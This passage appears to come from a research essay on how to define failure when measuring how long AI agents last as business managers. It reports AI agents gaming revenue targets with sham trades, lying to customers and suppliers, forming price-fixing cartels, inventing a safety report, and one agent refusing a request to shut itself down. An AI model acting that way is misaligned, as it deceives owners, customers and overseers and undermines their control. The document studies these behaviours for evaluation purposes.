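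Recovery seems to depend heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the error. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because they had less help from their surroundings in finding a fix. In a shop, a stock count exposes a wrong belief about deliveries within minutes, but a wrong belief about why customers are leaving may last for months.

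### An endpoint or a warning sign?

For most businesses, a false belief is more useful as a warning sign than as an endpoint. To test this warning sign, researchers could compare the hazard of a later failure, such as bankruptcy, on days when the agent holds a material false belief with the hazard on other days. They should not just compare runs in which the agent ever held such a belief with runs in which it never did, because an agent has more time to form false beliefs in a longer run, and so false beliefs might appear to keep businesses alive.

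Detecting the warning from transcripts alone is difficult. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of coding runs and asked whether each run had already passed the point of no recovery. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it caught at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the best of six leading models found the exact first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. Good business records make part of this job easier, because software can compare a stated bank balance with the real one without interpreting a transcript.

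A material false belief can still be the right endpoint when acting on it once could cause an irreversible loss. An agent that wrongly believes a large trade has not gone through may place it again and lose a client's money before anyone can correct it. In an ordinary shop, ending the run at the first error would usually be wasteful. With a recovery rate of 0.25 in the three-state model, an owner who replaced each agent at its first error would do so about every 33 steps, and five times out of six the agent would have corrected the error itself.

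## How low may performance fall before it counts as failure?

An agent can pay its bills, use its tools every day and know exactly what is in stock, and still run the business too badly to be worth keeping. A performance floor sets a minimum for profit, assets or service, and falling below it counts as a failure event. Bankruptcy is also a floor, set at zero, but most owners expect a manager to do more than stay out of debt.

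### Six possible floors

| Floor | What it assumes | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| The starting balance | The owner could have kept the money safe by doing nothing | An owner who wants the original stake back |
| A fixed profit, such as $500 a month | Income arrives steadily, and the target suits the size of the business | An owner who has to pay rent or a loan out of the profit |
| A simple rule-based program | The program faces the same market with the same information | A buyer choosing between an AI agent and cheaper software |
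| A human manager | The person has the same tools, time and starting money | An employer deciding who should run the shop |
| The agent's own past level | The past level was good enough, and the market has not changed | An operator watching for deterioration, for instance after a software update |
| A maximum fall from peak assets | The assets have a reliable price every day | An investor, or the client of a trading account |

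A floor set at the starting balance is harder to meet in some businesses than in others, even though it looks like the most neutral choice. An idle agent meets it in E-Commerce Bench but falls below it on the first day in Vending-Bench, where it must pay a daily fee.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) judged agents running a simulated export shop by whether they preserved their starting balance. Fifteen models each ran the shop ten times, starting with $80,000 each time, and 51% of the runs lost money. Only four models finished every run with at least $80,000. Pan and colleagues argue that a useful agent must preserve capital consistently, and that a few exceptional runs don't make up for frequent losses. That standard is right for someone who owns one shop, but an investor with stakes in fifty can absorb some losses and may reasonably care more about the average result.

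The floor also depends on whether unsold stock counts toward the balance. In one Business Arena run, GPT-5.5 had no cash on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock, some of it hardly selling. If the stock was worth what it cost, the business was still above its starting balance. The agent sold off the slow goods, paused its advertising, raised prices to protect its margins and kept trading. A floor based on cash alone would have ended the run just before this recovery.

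A fixed profit target suits some businesses much better than others. Chen and colleagues compare Claude Fable 5's results in two simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, its average balance grew fairly steadily from $500 to about $5,700 over the year, so a monthly profit target would have made sense once the machine was running. In CEO-Bench, such a target would have ended its best run in the first month, when it was spending heavily. That run became the most profitable by any model.

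An employer would naturally compare an agent with a human manager, but Vending-Bench had only one human participant, so the evidence is thin. A fair comparison also has to include pay. Claude Fable 5's best CEO-Bench run cost $265 in model fees, while a human manager on $80,000 a year would cost about $110,000 over the same 500 days. If the minimum acceptable performance is the human's profit before wages, an agent could fall short of it and still leave the owner better off.

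Customers and regulators may need a minimum standard for something other than money. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average net worth in Business Arena, $188,488, but it turned only 57% of customer inquiries into sales, compared with 84% for Claude Opus 4.8. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations of trading rules per run and $51,750 in fines. If the standard is a minimum profit, those fines are just another cost, so a more profitable agent could break the same rules and pass.

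### How a floor reverses a ranking

The CEO-Bench results show how much the choice of floor matters. Chen and colleagues list the final balance of only each model's best run, so two models have a range in the last column.

| Manager | Bankruptcies | Best final cash | Runs ending with at least $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12,630,078 | 1 or 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11,313,982 | 1 |
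| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2,399,209 | 1 or 2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,346 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $75,126 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $43,598 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,260 | 0 |
| Rule-based program | None in its best setting | $15,756,408 | 1 of 1 |

Qwen 3.7 Max ranks above Claude Fable 5 if only bankruptcy counts as failure. If failure means finishing with less than $1 million, Claude Fable 5 ranks higher because it succeeded at least once, while even Qwen 3.7 Max's best run lost 63% of the company's money. An owner who put $1 million into each model's three companies would have finished with at least $12.6 million in total from Fable 5 and at most $1.1 million from Qwen.

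Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs went bankrupt, while at least 43 and possibly 45 ended below the starting balance. All 48 did worse than the rule-based program, so if failure meant doing worse than that program, counting failures would not distinguish the best model from the worst.

The timing of the check matters as much as the level of the floor. Almost any business drops below its starting cash when it first buys stock or advertising, so an owner can't enforce this floor from the first day. But checking only on the last day lets large losses go unnoticed. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million partway through one run, yet none of its runs ended above $33,260, so that run lost at least 99% of its peak. A study could set a low floor for the first few months and raise it once the company has had time to earn back its early spending.

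### Is a simple program a fair opponent?

Comparing the agent with a simple program tests whether the owner needs a language model. The fixed-price program in CEO-Bench does no market research and negotiates no corporate contracts, yet Claude Fable 5's best run earned only about 80% as much.

However, the program had two advantages over the agents. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same random seed that the agents faced, and reported the best one. The program also took the best advertising channel for its customers directly from the simulator's table, whereas the agents had to work this out from sales data. The result shows that a simple strategy can make $15.8 million in this market, but not that someone without inside knowledge would have picked that strategy in advance. Choosing the settings on some seeds and testing them on others would give a fairer floor.

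Pan and colleagues avoided part of this problem. Their expert-designed strategies used only information that the agents could also see, and the best one still reached $436,195, more than twice the highest model average. It was a complex program that kept updating its estimates of demand and used them to set prices, advertising and orders. Several other strategies also beat most of the models. The people who wrote these programs may have known the simulator well, but the gap is large enough that the models probably could have earned much more.

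An agent that performs worse than a rule-based program has not necessarily broken down. It may have been a poor choice from the start and still be working as well as it did on the first day. Using the program's performance as a minimum standard is therefore better for choosing a manager than for identifying when one failed.

### A maximum fall from the peak

A drawdown is a fall in assets from an earlier high point. If A_t is the value of the assets on day t and M_t is the highest value up to that day, the current drawdown is

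D_t = (M_t − A_t) / M_t.

With a drawdown limit of 50%, the GPT-5.5 company that reached $6.58 million would have counted as a failure at about $3.3 million, while there was still plenty to save. Claude Fable 5's early spending caused a drawdown of 37%, which would have counted as a failure with a limit of 30% but not with a limit of 50%.

Fan and colleagues calculated a related figure for E-Commerce Bench. Five of the 18 models averaged more than half: Qwen3.5-Plus (98%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (69%), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both 59%), and Qwen3.6-Plus (58%). These five include all four models that ever went bankrupt. GLM 5.2 at its "high" reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had the lowest averages, from 13% to 14%.

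The measure overlaps with bankruptcy partly because of how it is calculated. A run that ends in debt has lost more than 100%, so two such runs out of five push the average above 40% whatever happens in the other three. GPT-5.5's two bankrupt runs each scored at least 110%, so its other three averaged about 25% at most. The measure is more informative for Qwen3.6-Plus, which never went bankrupt but finished with an average of ¥47,000 out of ¥100,000.

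A drawdown limit can also fail to catch poor management. Kimi K2.6 lost 30% of its starting money on average, yet its average drawdown was 38%, within a limit of 50%. This can happen because drawdown is measured from the peak, which stays low if an agent never makes a profit.

Fan and colleagues divide the largest fall in assets by the highest assets of the whole year, even if that peak came later, so their figure differs slightly from the drawdown defined above. Suppose a shop falls from ¥100,000 to ¥40,000 and then grows to ¥400,000. Its drawdown at the low point was 60%, but their figure is ¥60,000 divided by ¥400,000, or 15%. Later success makes an early crisis look small, and nobody can calculate the figure until the year is over. It works as a score, but a failure event has to be defined using the daily drawdown.

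Their measure of assets also leaves out unsold stock. An agent that spends ¥60,000 of its ¥100,000 on goods has a 60% drawdown at once, even if it bought them cheaply and will sell them within a week. That overstates the loss of a good buyer, but if nobody wants the goods, it's close to the real loss, since liquidating stock in this simulation recovers only 10% of its cost. A trading account has less of this problem because its holdings usually have a market price.

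### Bad weeks and false alarms

Even an agent that manages a business well will have bad weeks. Suppose it has a 5% chance of earning less than the floor in any given week, independently of other weeks. If one week below the floor counts as failure, the agent will "fail" after 20 weeks on average, even though nothing is wrong with it.

The usual remedy is a grace period of k bad weeks in a row. Let p be the chance of a bad week and E_k the average wait for k of them in a row. The agent first needs k − 1 in a row, which takes E_(k−1) weeks on average. The next week is bad with probability p, which completes the sequence. Otherwise the count starts again. So

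E_k = E_(k−1) + 1 + (1 − p)·E_k, which gives E_k = (E_(k−1) + 1)/p.

Starting from E₀ = 0, the waits are 20 weeks, then 21/0.05 = 420 weeks, then 421/0.05 = 8,420 weeks. The general formula is

E_k = (1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p)·pᵏ).

The same formula gives the average delay in detecting an agent that really has become worse. The last three columns of the table show this delay for agents whose chance of a bad week has risen from 5% to 20%, 50% or 100%.

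| Bad weeks in a row | Average wait for a false alarm | Healthy agents failed in a 52-week study | Delay at 20% | Delay at 50% | Delay at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 weeks | 93% | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 2 | 420 weeks | 11% | 30 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 8,420 weeks | 0.6% | 155 weeks | 14 weeks | 3 weeks |

A grace period only slightly delays the detection of a complete collapse, because every week is then bad. Partial declines take far longer to detect. If an agent had four times as many bad weeks as before, the three-week rule would take three years on average to count it as failed.

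The best rule depends on the costs of false alarms and late detection. Suppose each false alarm costs $300 in staff time and each bad week costs $400. If an agent declines to a 50% chance of a bad week, the two-week rule allows, on average, two more bad weeks before detection than the one-week rule, which costs $800. But it saves about $740 a year in false alarms, so it pays if such declines happen less than about once a year. A three-week rule costs another $1,600 per decline and saves only another $35 a year, so it would pay only if such declines happened less than once in 45 years.

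These numbers assume that weeks are independent, which is rarely true in real shops. A late delivery can spoil two or three weeks in a row. Suppose that bad weeks still make up 5% of the total, but half of them are followed by another bad week. Starting from a good week, the average wait for a false alarm drops from 420 weeks to 78 under the two-week rule, and from 8,420 weeks (about 160 years) to 158 weeks (about three years) under the three-week rule.

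Seasonal slumps are a worse problem because they last for months. If an ice-cream shop earns less than the floor throughout a ten-week winter, its manager will fail every year under any rule that counts ten or fewer consecutive weeks below the floor as failure. The owner could compare each week with the same week of the previous year, but a new shop has no previous year. In a simulation, researchers can run a simple program in the same market and apply the floor to the difference between the agent's results and the program's. A recession or slow season would then lower both results, and the agent would fail only if it did much worse than the program.

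### Control charts

Factories deal with this problem by using control charts, which plot a measurement over time around its average and mark a limit on each side. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause. According to IEEE's *Control charts*, Walter Shewhart developed the method at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, and the limits are three standard deviations above and below the average. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, puts the chance of a false alarm at 0.27% per point, or about one in every 370 points, if the data follow a normal distribution.

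For a shop, only the lower limit signals failure. If weekly profit averages $700 with a standard deviation of $200, a limit three standard deviations below the average is $100, and a healthy agent falls below it once in 741 weeks. If the agent's average drops to $500, its first week below $100 will come after 44 weeks on average. A single limit therefore detects sudden collapses well but can take months to detect a moderate decline.

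A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects such declines faster by adding up small shortfalls. If x_t is the profit in week t, μ the normal average and σ the standard deviation, the running total is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (μ − x_t)/σ − κ).

The allowance κ keeps ordinary variation from building up. The total never drops below zero, so earlier good weeks can't offset a later decline. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold. The table compares three rules for the shop whose average drops from $700 to $500.

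| Rule | Average wait for a false alarm | Average delay in detecting the drop |
|---|---|---|
| One week below $100 | 741 weeks | 44 weeks |
| Nine weeks in a row below $700 | 1,022 weeks | 24 weeks |
| CUSUM with κ = 0.5 and a threshold of 5 | About 940 weeks | About 10 weeks |

The CUSUM is better than the single limit in both respects. All three rules assume that weekly profits are independent and normally distributed, so an owner should test the rules on records from healthy runs before relying on them.

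Researchers have begun to use similar methods on AI agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step. It keeps running totals like a CUSUM, and its alarm threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. *E-valuator* (2025) checks agents' work step by step and reports how often it wrongly flags a successful run and how long an unsuccessful run continues before detection. Its tests include school mathematics and medical questions, which have correct answers. There is no correct answer to compare a shop's weekly profit with, so someone still has to decide what a healthy run looks like.

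The main weakness of using an agent's own past as the floor is that its past may be a poor standard. An agent that loses $50 every week is stable, so a control chart based on its own results would never raise an alarm. An agent that started unusually well would look like a failure when it returned to a normal level. Updating the average as the business changes creates another problem. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that fixed baselines raise alarms when agents legitimately learn, while moving baselines miss a decline that is slow enough. A fixed minimum profit can catch both the steady loss and the slow decline, and the chart can then help show whether a dip below the minimum is more than bad luck.

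### Is every floor arbitrary?

One objection to a performance floor is that the number is arbitrary. If the floor is $1,000,000, an agent fails when its balance drops from $1,000,001 to $999,999, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. A researcher could also pick the floor after seeing the results and make almost any model look good or bad.

Employers and investors often set such numbers. A bank may require a shop's income to stay above a certain multiple of its loan payments, a sales manager may have a quarterly target, and a trading firm may close a trader's account after a fixed loss. These floors are partly arbitrary too, but each is tied to a decision, and someone bears the loss if that decision is wrong. A breach often leads first to a warning or a renegotiation. A benchmark has no lender or employer, so its designers need to state who would use its floor, such as an owner who would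 close any company that had lost money after 500 days.

Bankruptcy doesn't escape this objection either, since somebody has to choose the starting money and the grace period.

A more practical test is whether a different floor would have changed the result. In CEO-Bench, no model's best run ended between $365,346 and $2.4 million, so any floor in that range gives the same three models at least one success, and the choice of $1 million in particular needs no defense. The choice matters much more at lower floors, because the best runs of eight models ended between $33,000 and $76,000. Of the 16 models, 12 would have at least one success with a floor of $30,000, nine with $50,000 and four with $80,000.

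E-Commerce Bench's 50% drawdown line is less robust. Fan and colleagues found that slightly changing which daily records they used raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's drawdown from 45.0% to 50.2%, making it the sixth model over the line. The same five models exceed a 55% line under both calculations.

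## Does a human rescue, shutdown or dismissal count as failure?

Software ends a simulated run as soon as the agent breaks the rule, but in a real shop a person has to decide to end it. People usually step in much earlier by refusing a purchase, adding money, rewriting the agent's instructions, swapping its language model or closing the shop. Agents in real businesses therefore rarely have the undisturbed runs that simulations measure, and anyone studying their lifetimes has to decide how to count each intervention.

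### Project Vend

The prompt for the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, told the agent that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic reports no bankruptcy, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Its steepest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It also announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days. The agent survived under the rule in its prompt but failed in the judgment of Anthropic, which concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business.

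From the start, Andon Labs' staff restocked this shop for an hourly fee and acted as its wholesaler without telling the agent. Human help alone shouldn't count as failure here, because the shop depended on it for restocking.

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave the agent a customer database, a web browser and a stock list showing what each item cost, and prompted it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. By December 2025, loss-making weeks had become rare, and the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Too much changed at once to tell how much each change helped, though Anthropic ranks the compulsory checks among the most useful. It doubts the value of a second agent, which it made chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added this agent, but the agent also tripled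 refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused.

Staff repeatedly stepped in. The agent could not pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. One employee stopped the two agents from setting a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958. Another pointed out that the agent had no authority to hire a security officer, and that its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. When the agent announced that an employee called Mihir was the chief executive, the project's overseers had to take back control. Anthropic judged the agent "not quite" ready to run a machine in other workplaces.

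Anthropic changed the model running the shop twice, so the number of runs depends on how the agent is defined. If each model is a separate agent, there were three runs, and Anthropic ended the first two by dismissing the agent. If the agent is the whole system, including its notes, its tools and whichever model is current, the changes were maintenance, and a single run was still going in December 2025.

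### Interventions that prevented a loss

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) gives total sales of over $14,000, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by staff.

Some of these interventions prevented much larger losses. During one promotion, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 from that credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether the promotion was viable, the agent calculated that it had taken $40 for goods that would cost about $493,000. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. In another case, people impersonating an Andon Labs employee persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The orders were stopped only because a person had to approve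 the final purchase.

At least one breakdown happened because nobody stepped in. Staff handled refunds by hand, and when they did not respond for some time, an agent acting as chief executive wrote screens of capital letters about a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks. Removing the staff would not have fairly tested how well this agent coped alone, because it had, by design, no way to pay a refund itself.

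### The AI-run shop and café of 2026

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in April 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson describes them as having no human decision-makers. Petersson also doubts that people could now run the original vending machine much better than an agent does, but he concedes that a shop or a café is messier, and the results so far support that concession.

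In San Francisco, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported soon after the opening that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September the balance was down to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the language model, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate the money would last until about spring 2027, with two years left on the lease.

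Even this may be too generous, because Andon Labs formally employs the staff and signed the lease, so it may well be paying some costs that never appear in the agent's balance. Two full-time workers at $20 an hour would cost about $35,000 over five months, before any rent or stock. An owner who covers such costs is continually rescuing the business, without a log entry to show when.

The Stockholm café run by Mona, an agent using Google's Gemini, seems to be in a similar position. It opened in mid-April with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within a month it had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Some of the spending was the one-off cost of opening, but the agent had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026)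 reports that the café was still open but unprofitable in November. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many the cost of running the agent matched or exceeded revenue. Even counting all the sales, the café had at most about $10,700 left in May, which would hardly pay baristas for another six months. Andon Labs has probably been covering part of the cost, and an agent can't fail by going bankrupt while its owner pays the bills.

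Accounts differ on who makes the decisions. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna listed orders, art deals and schedule changes that it had approved itself, and said it took only problems such as a broken checkout tool to its human "Board". The SFGate reporter quoted on Slashdot thought people had to rubber-stamp every decision. Felix Carson, a clerk at the shop, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores its instructions to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended, but he also calls it a decent manager.

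Luna and humans also shared the work of the shop's first dismissal, in August. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna then recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed it and carried it out, according to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026). In Stockholm, an Andon Labs employee who lives near the café looks after the till and the technical side but rarely comes by, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The baristas do much of the correcting. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes an episode in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven.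 The baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

### Four ways to treat an intervention

Medical researchers have a well-developed answer to this problem. A patient in a diabetes trial may need extra medication because the trial drug isn't working, or may stop taking the drug. The guideline ICH E9(R1), which an international body of drug regulators and manufacturers adopted in 2019, calls these intercurrent events, meaning events after treatment starts that affect what later measurements mean or whether they exist. Under the guideline, researchers should decide in advance how to treat each kind of event, because that choice determines which question they are answering.

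Suppose a shop starts with $3,000 and loses $50 every day, and failure means a balance below zero. At the end of day 40, with $1,000 left, the owner adds $2,000. The agent keeps losing $50 a day, and the balance falls below zero on day 101. Four of the guideline's strategies can be applied to this case.

| How the study treats the $2,000 | Strategy in E9(R1) | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| As the failure itself | Composite variable | 40 days |
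| As the end of observation | While on treatment | At least 40 days |
| As part of normal operation | Treatment policy | 101 days |
| By asking what would have happened without it | Hypothetical | 61 days |

The same log gives lifetimes of 40, 61 and 101 days, plus a minimum of 40 days. An owner who wants to go on holiday needs the 40-day figure, which is how long the agent can manage without help. A company that will always have staff on hand can use 101 days, provided that it counts the $2,000 and the staff's time as costs. The 61-day figure is the fairest for comparing two agents whose owners differ in generosity, but it is easy to calculate here only because the shop loses exactly $50 a day. Stopping the record at day 40 suits measures such as average daily profit before anyone intervened, but it shows only that the agent lasted at least 40 days.

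A fifth strategy, called principal stratum, would include only agents that would never need a rescue. Nobody can identify these agents in advance, and excluding every agent that needs help would leave a reliability study with little to measure.

A permanent dismissal rules out the treatment-policy strategy for the agent, just as a trial cannot measure a patient's blood sugar after death. The business may continue, but its later results belong to the new manager. The reason for the dismissal also matters. If a company moves all its agents to a new model on the same day, the date is unrelated to how well any of them was doing, and ordinary censoring is appropriate. If it replaces only the agents in the worst shops, the dismissals are much closer to records of failure.

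A removal should be dated to the day a person takes control, even if the agent objects, because an owner with access to the bank account doesn't need its agreement. Lichtenberg describes an Andon Labs agent, Vendo, that bought supplies for a *Fortune* conference and refused when a member of the magazine's staff asked it to terminate itself and hand control to a human. The refusal may have been correct, since staff were trying to trick the agent as a test, and it had also rejected a forged letter.

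### Why ordinary censoring flatters the agent

Owners usually step in because an agent is in trouble. Treating a rescue as ordinary censoring ignores this, because it assumes that the rescued agent would otherwise have done about as well as those still running.

Suppose 1,000 agents run shops for a year. Each month, a tenth of those still running unaided get into trouble that would bankrupt them by the end of the month. Owners notice three quarters of these cases in time and rescue the agent, which then leaves the study. In the first month, 75 agents leave and 25 go bankrupt. The standard calculation removes the 75 first and puts the hazard at 25/925, or 2.7%, when it would have been 10% without rescues. Over twelve months the difference compounds:

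- estimated survival with rescues as censoring: (1 − 25/925)¹² = 72%
- survival if nobody had stepped in: 0.9¹² = 28%

If only bankruptcy counts as failure, better supervision makes the survival estimate less accurate. If owners stepped in every time an agent was heading for bankruptcy, no agent would go bankrupt, and the estimate would be 100% even though the agents were just as bad.

Counting every intervention as a failure gives the right answer in this example only because every rescue was necessary. If owners also stepped in each month with another 5% of agents that would have been fine without help, this method would put survival at 0.85¹², or 14%, because it would count the owners' unnecessary interventions as agent failures.

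In a simulation, researchers can check whether a rescue was necessary by copying the run, as they can with a loop. In a real shop, they can at least report a range for the survival rate without rescues. At the end of the year in the original example, about 280 agents are still running unaided, 540 have been rescued and 180 are bankrupt. The rate is therefore between 28%, if every rescued agent would have failed, and 82%, if none would have. A statistician can narrow the range by giving extra weight to unaided agents whose cash and sales resembled those of the rescued ones. This works only if the records show why owners stepped in and if some agents in similar trouble got no help.

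Even a perfect estimate of the unaided lifetime may not describe an agent that works alone. An agent that knows a person must approve each purchase may propose riskier ones than it would without that check.

### Misconduct in a profitable business

An owner might also dismiss a highly profitable agent because of how it makes its money. The clearest experiment on this is in *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), where six agents ran a simulated coffee supply chain of two farms, two roasters and two retailers. When the agents were only trying to maximise net income over 90 days, the researchers saw no misconduct, and no roaster under evaluation messaged its rival.

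They then shortened the runs to 30 days and told both roasters that they would lose their jobs unless they reached $20,000 in revenue, more than any model had earned in that time without a target. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and four models took turns running the other. In one run, two GPT-6 Astra agents each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilo, about 60 times the market price, so each booked $30,000 in revenue. They agreed to pay in 90 days, after the run would end.

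In a second experiment, the target was a net income of $8,000. One pair of agents sold each other a kilo of green coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost. Each booked the sale as profit and listed the kilo it had bought as stock worth $12,000. One roaster then turned away real orders because filling them would have used up this stock. A third version of the test revalued all stock at market prices at the end, which made most such trades pointless.

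| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target | Income target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The table counts runs with a circular trade at an inflated price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal, so its count was zero in nine runs, but its true rate could be as high as 28%.

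CoffeeBench ends a run early only for bankruptcy, so none of this misconduct could end one. Dismissing agents for missing a performance target would have been worse, because it would have kept those that inflated their revenue and probably removed those that refused to. Sugiura and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the prompt, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the inflated trades. This is encouraging, but audits are still necessary if an agent behaves only when warned about them.

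Agents in vending simulations have also broken rules while earning record sums. Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year with about $8,017, nearly 50% more than Gemini 3 Pro, while lying to customers about refunds and to suppliers about exclusivity, according to Inc. Claude Opus 5 later set a higher record while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds and breaking agreements with rivals, TechRepublic reports. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less and still sometimes fixed prices. The next model, Claude Fable 5, reversed that improvement, forming price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

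It is hard to know how much of this applies to real shops. The prompt in the vending simulation tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, and an agent may reasonably treat such a test as a game in which bluffing is allowed. But agents running real machines have misbehaved too. Andon Labs found that an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, when asked for a safety inspection report, invented one saying there were no fire hazards. An AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), says that Luna lied about store actions and surveilled employees.

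### A failure event or a separate measure?

The case for ending a run at misconduct is that a manager who falsifies the accounts usually loses the job, however profitable the shop is. The owner may also face fines or lawsuits that the simulation leaves out. If misconduct doesn't affect measured lifetime, the longest-lived agents may include some that no owner could keep. Under this rule, Claude Fable 5 would have failed in at least nine of those 12 runs, even though a cartel tends to raise profits.

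One argument for measuring misconduct separately is that it varies widely in severity. Claude Fable 5 once falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, as many human buyers have done. Ending the run there would treat a bluff like a forged safety report and discard everything the agent did afterwards. The measured lifetime would also depend on how closely researchers read the logs, since a heavily monitored agent would seem to fail sooner than an identical unmonitored one. In CoffeeBench, it would also depend on the rival. Under the revenue target, GPT-6 Astra made inflated trades in every run with Kimi K3.1 Pro and in none with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

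The best compromise is probably to fix in advance a short list of acts for which the owner would remove the agent at once, such as falsifying accounts, inventing safety records or making unauthorised payments. Lesser offences can be counted separately, per month of operation, and published beside the survival curve. Any minimum performance threshold should be checked against accounts from which an auditor has removed sham trades.

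The list also has to specify whether an attempt counts as failure. On the first day of one run, GPT-6 Astra proposed an inflated trade to Claude Sonnet 5.5, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5's refusal prevented it. GPT-6 Astra failed that day if a proposal is enough, but never failed in that run if the trade has to be completed.

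## How much does the definition change the measured failure rate?

Someone has to propose a sham trade before anyone can complete it, so a study that counts the proposal as failure never records an agent's failure later than a study that counts only the completed trade. Many pairs of failure events have a fixed order like this, and the order determines which definition gives the higher failure rate. The size of the difference depends on the business, the owner and the length of the study. In a simple model of a shop, the same agents have a one-year failure rate of 97% or 19%, depending on the definition.

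### When one event always comes first

Suppose that event A never comes later than event B, and let T_A and T_B be the days on which they occur in a run. If A has not occurred by day t, then T_A is greater than t. T_B is at least as large as T_A, so B has not occurred by day t either. Every run that has survived A has therefore also survived B, and

S_A(t) = P(T_A > t) ≤ P(T_B > t) = S_B(t).

When one failure event must happen before another, the survival curve for the earlier event is never higher than the curve for the later one. For example, a shop must have one overdrawn morning before it can have ten in a row and go bankrupt. E-Commerce Bench had 17 runs with an overdraft and 10 bankruptcies. The same is true of drawdowns of 30% and 50%, and of a first false belief and a first material false belief. But the curves for abandonment and bankruptcy can cross, because an agent can overspend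 and go bankrupt without ever abandoning the shop.

The hazards need not follow the same order. Suppose that half of all agents break down on day 10, the other half never do, and every broken agent goes bankrupt 100 days later. On day 110 the hazard of bankruptcy is 50% and the hazard of breakdown is zero, although breakdown always comes first. The order applies only to H(t), the hazard accumulated since the start, because S(t) = exp(−H(t)) in continuous time and a lower survival curve therefore means a larger H(t).

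Estimated curves can violate the rule when some runs leave the study early. Suppose a study has three runs. One breaks down on day 10 and goes bankrupt on day 30, another leaves the study in good health on day 20, and the third is still healthy at the end. The breakdown on day 10 lowers the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival without breakdown to 67%, where it stays. Only two runs remain under observation by day 30, so the bankruptcy lowers the estimate of survival without bankruptcy to 50%. The estimated share of agents that avoid breakdown is then higher than the share that avoid bankruptcy, which is impossible here. This cannot happen if researchers follow every run to the same date.

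### A breakdown that takes months to cause a bankruptcy

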